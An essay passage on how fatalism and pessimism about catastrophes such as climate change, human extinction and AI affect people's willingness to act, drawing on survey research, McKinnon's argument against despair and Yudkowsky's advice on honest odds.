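Warning people of terrible consequences is different from telling them that effort is useless. Surveys come closer to testing fatalism. Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith reported in 2019 that people in several countries who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. Fatalism may have discouraged them, but people who don't want to pay may also find it convenient to think that paying would be useless. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reports mixed evidence on religious belief in the end times, and describes a study of young evangelicals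 who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than simply as destruction.

Matthew Billet and colleagues distinguished several beliefs about the end of the world in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. Their main survey covered 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to Felton (2026) in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*. Each participant answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of global risk, such as environmental disaster, war or dangerous technology.

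People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action against them. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* adds that people who felt they had some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic measures, while those who expected God or another supernatural force to cause it were less willing. This pattern fits the distinction between pessimism (expecting disaster) and fatalism (thinking it is out of human hands).

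The links were moderate. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, notes that a survey of this kind can't show that the beliefs caused the responses. The "extreme actions" were a strange mixture of spending 10% of GDP on the risk, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. People can agree to these in a survey without having to act on them, and overthrowing a government might well make a risk worse.

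Most people don't seem to be fatalists about extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants. Of 185 Americans in one sample, 92.4% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

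Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which made the stakes of extinction easier to grasp. This lowered the probability at which they would treat extinction as society's top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. But neither this exercise nor teaching another group to calculate expected value clearly changed how participants would divide resources between extinction and other problems. So people can believe that a danger is serious and that effort would help, and still put other things first.

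Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only worry, so they don't show whether the headlines led anyone to act or give up.

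### From the climate to the cosmos

These results apply only partly to arguments about the Great Filter. People who hear about climate change know its cause and many of the remedies, and each tenth of a degree of warming they prevent does some good. A late filter has no known cause and no obvious task, and success can seem all or nothing. If pessimists act because they feel some control, a story in which countless civilisations tried and failed could discourage them more than a gloomy climate message. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies heard such a story.

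The finding about sharing probably applies best to arguments about the long-run future of intelligence. Alarming ideas can spread widely among people who do little about them, and sharing a striking argument about dead civilisations is much easier than checking a physics experiment. But a few hundred researchers and officials might do most of the work against an unfamiliar danger, and a survey of the general public is weak evidence of how they would respond.

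### What to hope for when the odds are poor

The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues against giving up in *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014). She treats despair as a loss of hope, and considers people who despair because they think cutting their own emissions is ineffective or that they are unable to make a difference. She argues that both judgements are unsound, and that hope is valuable partly because it helps people act effectively.

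People easily mistake a small chance for no chance. If your signature on a petition has one chance in 100,000 of being the one that forces a government to act, and the action would save 1,000 lives, signing saves a hundredth of a life on average. That is well worth ten seconds' work, though you will almost certainly see no result. You can hope that the petition succeeds while expecting it to fail, because hoping for something requires wanting it and thinking it possible, but not thinking it likely.

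Some people advise acting as if success is possible. Card players call a similar policy "playing to your outs", which means making the move that wins if the card you need turns up.

It can be good advice to ignore the futures in which nothing we do matters. Suppose a hiker is lost in a snowstorm. There is a 90% chance that she will die whatever she does, an 8% chance that rescuers will find her if and only if she stays put, and a 2% chance that she will reach a hut if and only if she walks. She can ignore the 90% when choosing, because it is the same for both options, and staying put is four times as likely to save her. But if she assumes that there is a hut, she will walk, and cut her chance of surviving from 8% to 2%.

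Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, warned in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022) against assuming that a plan to save the world will work just because everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. He argues that people who reason this way have stopped thinking about the real world because it is too uncomfortable. People who allow themselves one convenient assumption tend to add others. If a plan depends on three unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, there is less than a 1% chance that all three are true. A plan that depends on one assumption with a 5% chance of being true is about six times as likely to matter.

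Yudkowsky advises people to keep their honest estimate of the odds and do work that would help if something unexpectedly went well, without deciding in advance what that will be. He also suggests measuring success by how much people improve humanity's "log odds" of survival. Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling counts equally. Raising the odds from one in a million to two in a million therefore counts as much as raising the chance of survival from 25% to 40%.

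Measuring progress by the log odds of survival may help people keep working when success is very unlikely, but it can mislead someone who isn't sure how bad the odds are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that our chance of survival is one in a million or 25%. One project would quadruple the odds in the first case, and another would double them in the second. The first project has the larger average gain in log odds, but it raises her overall estimate of our chance of survival by only about 1.5 in a million, while the second raises it by 7.5 percentage points.

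McKinnon's argument and Yudkowsky's warning are compatible. A person can recognize that a low chance is not zero without exaggerating it to keep up her spirits. An honest estimate also protects against reckless plans. Someone who is sure that everyone is doomed may think a dangerous scheme has no downside, but if humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without it, the scheme could destroy that chance.
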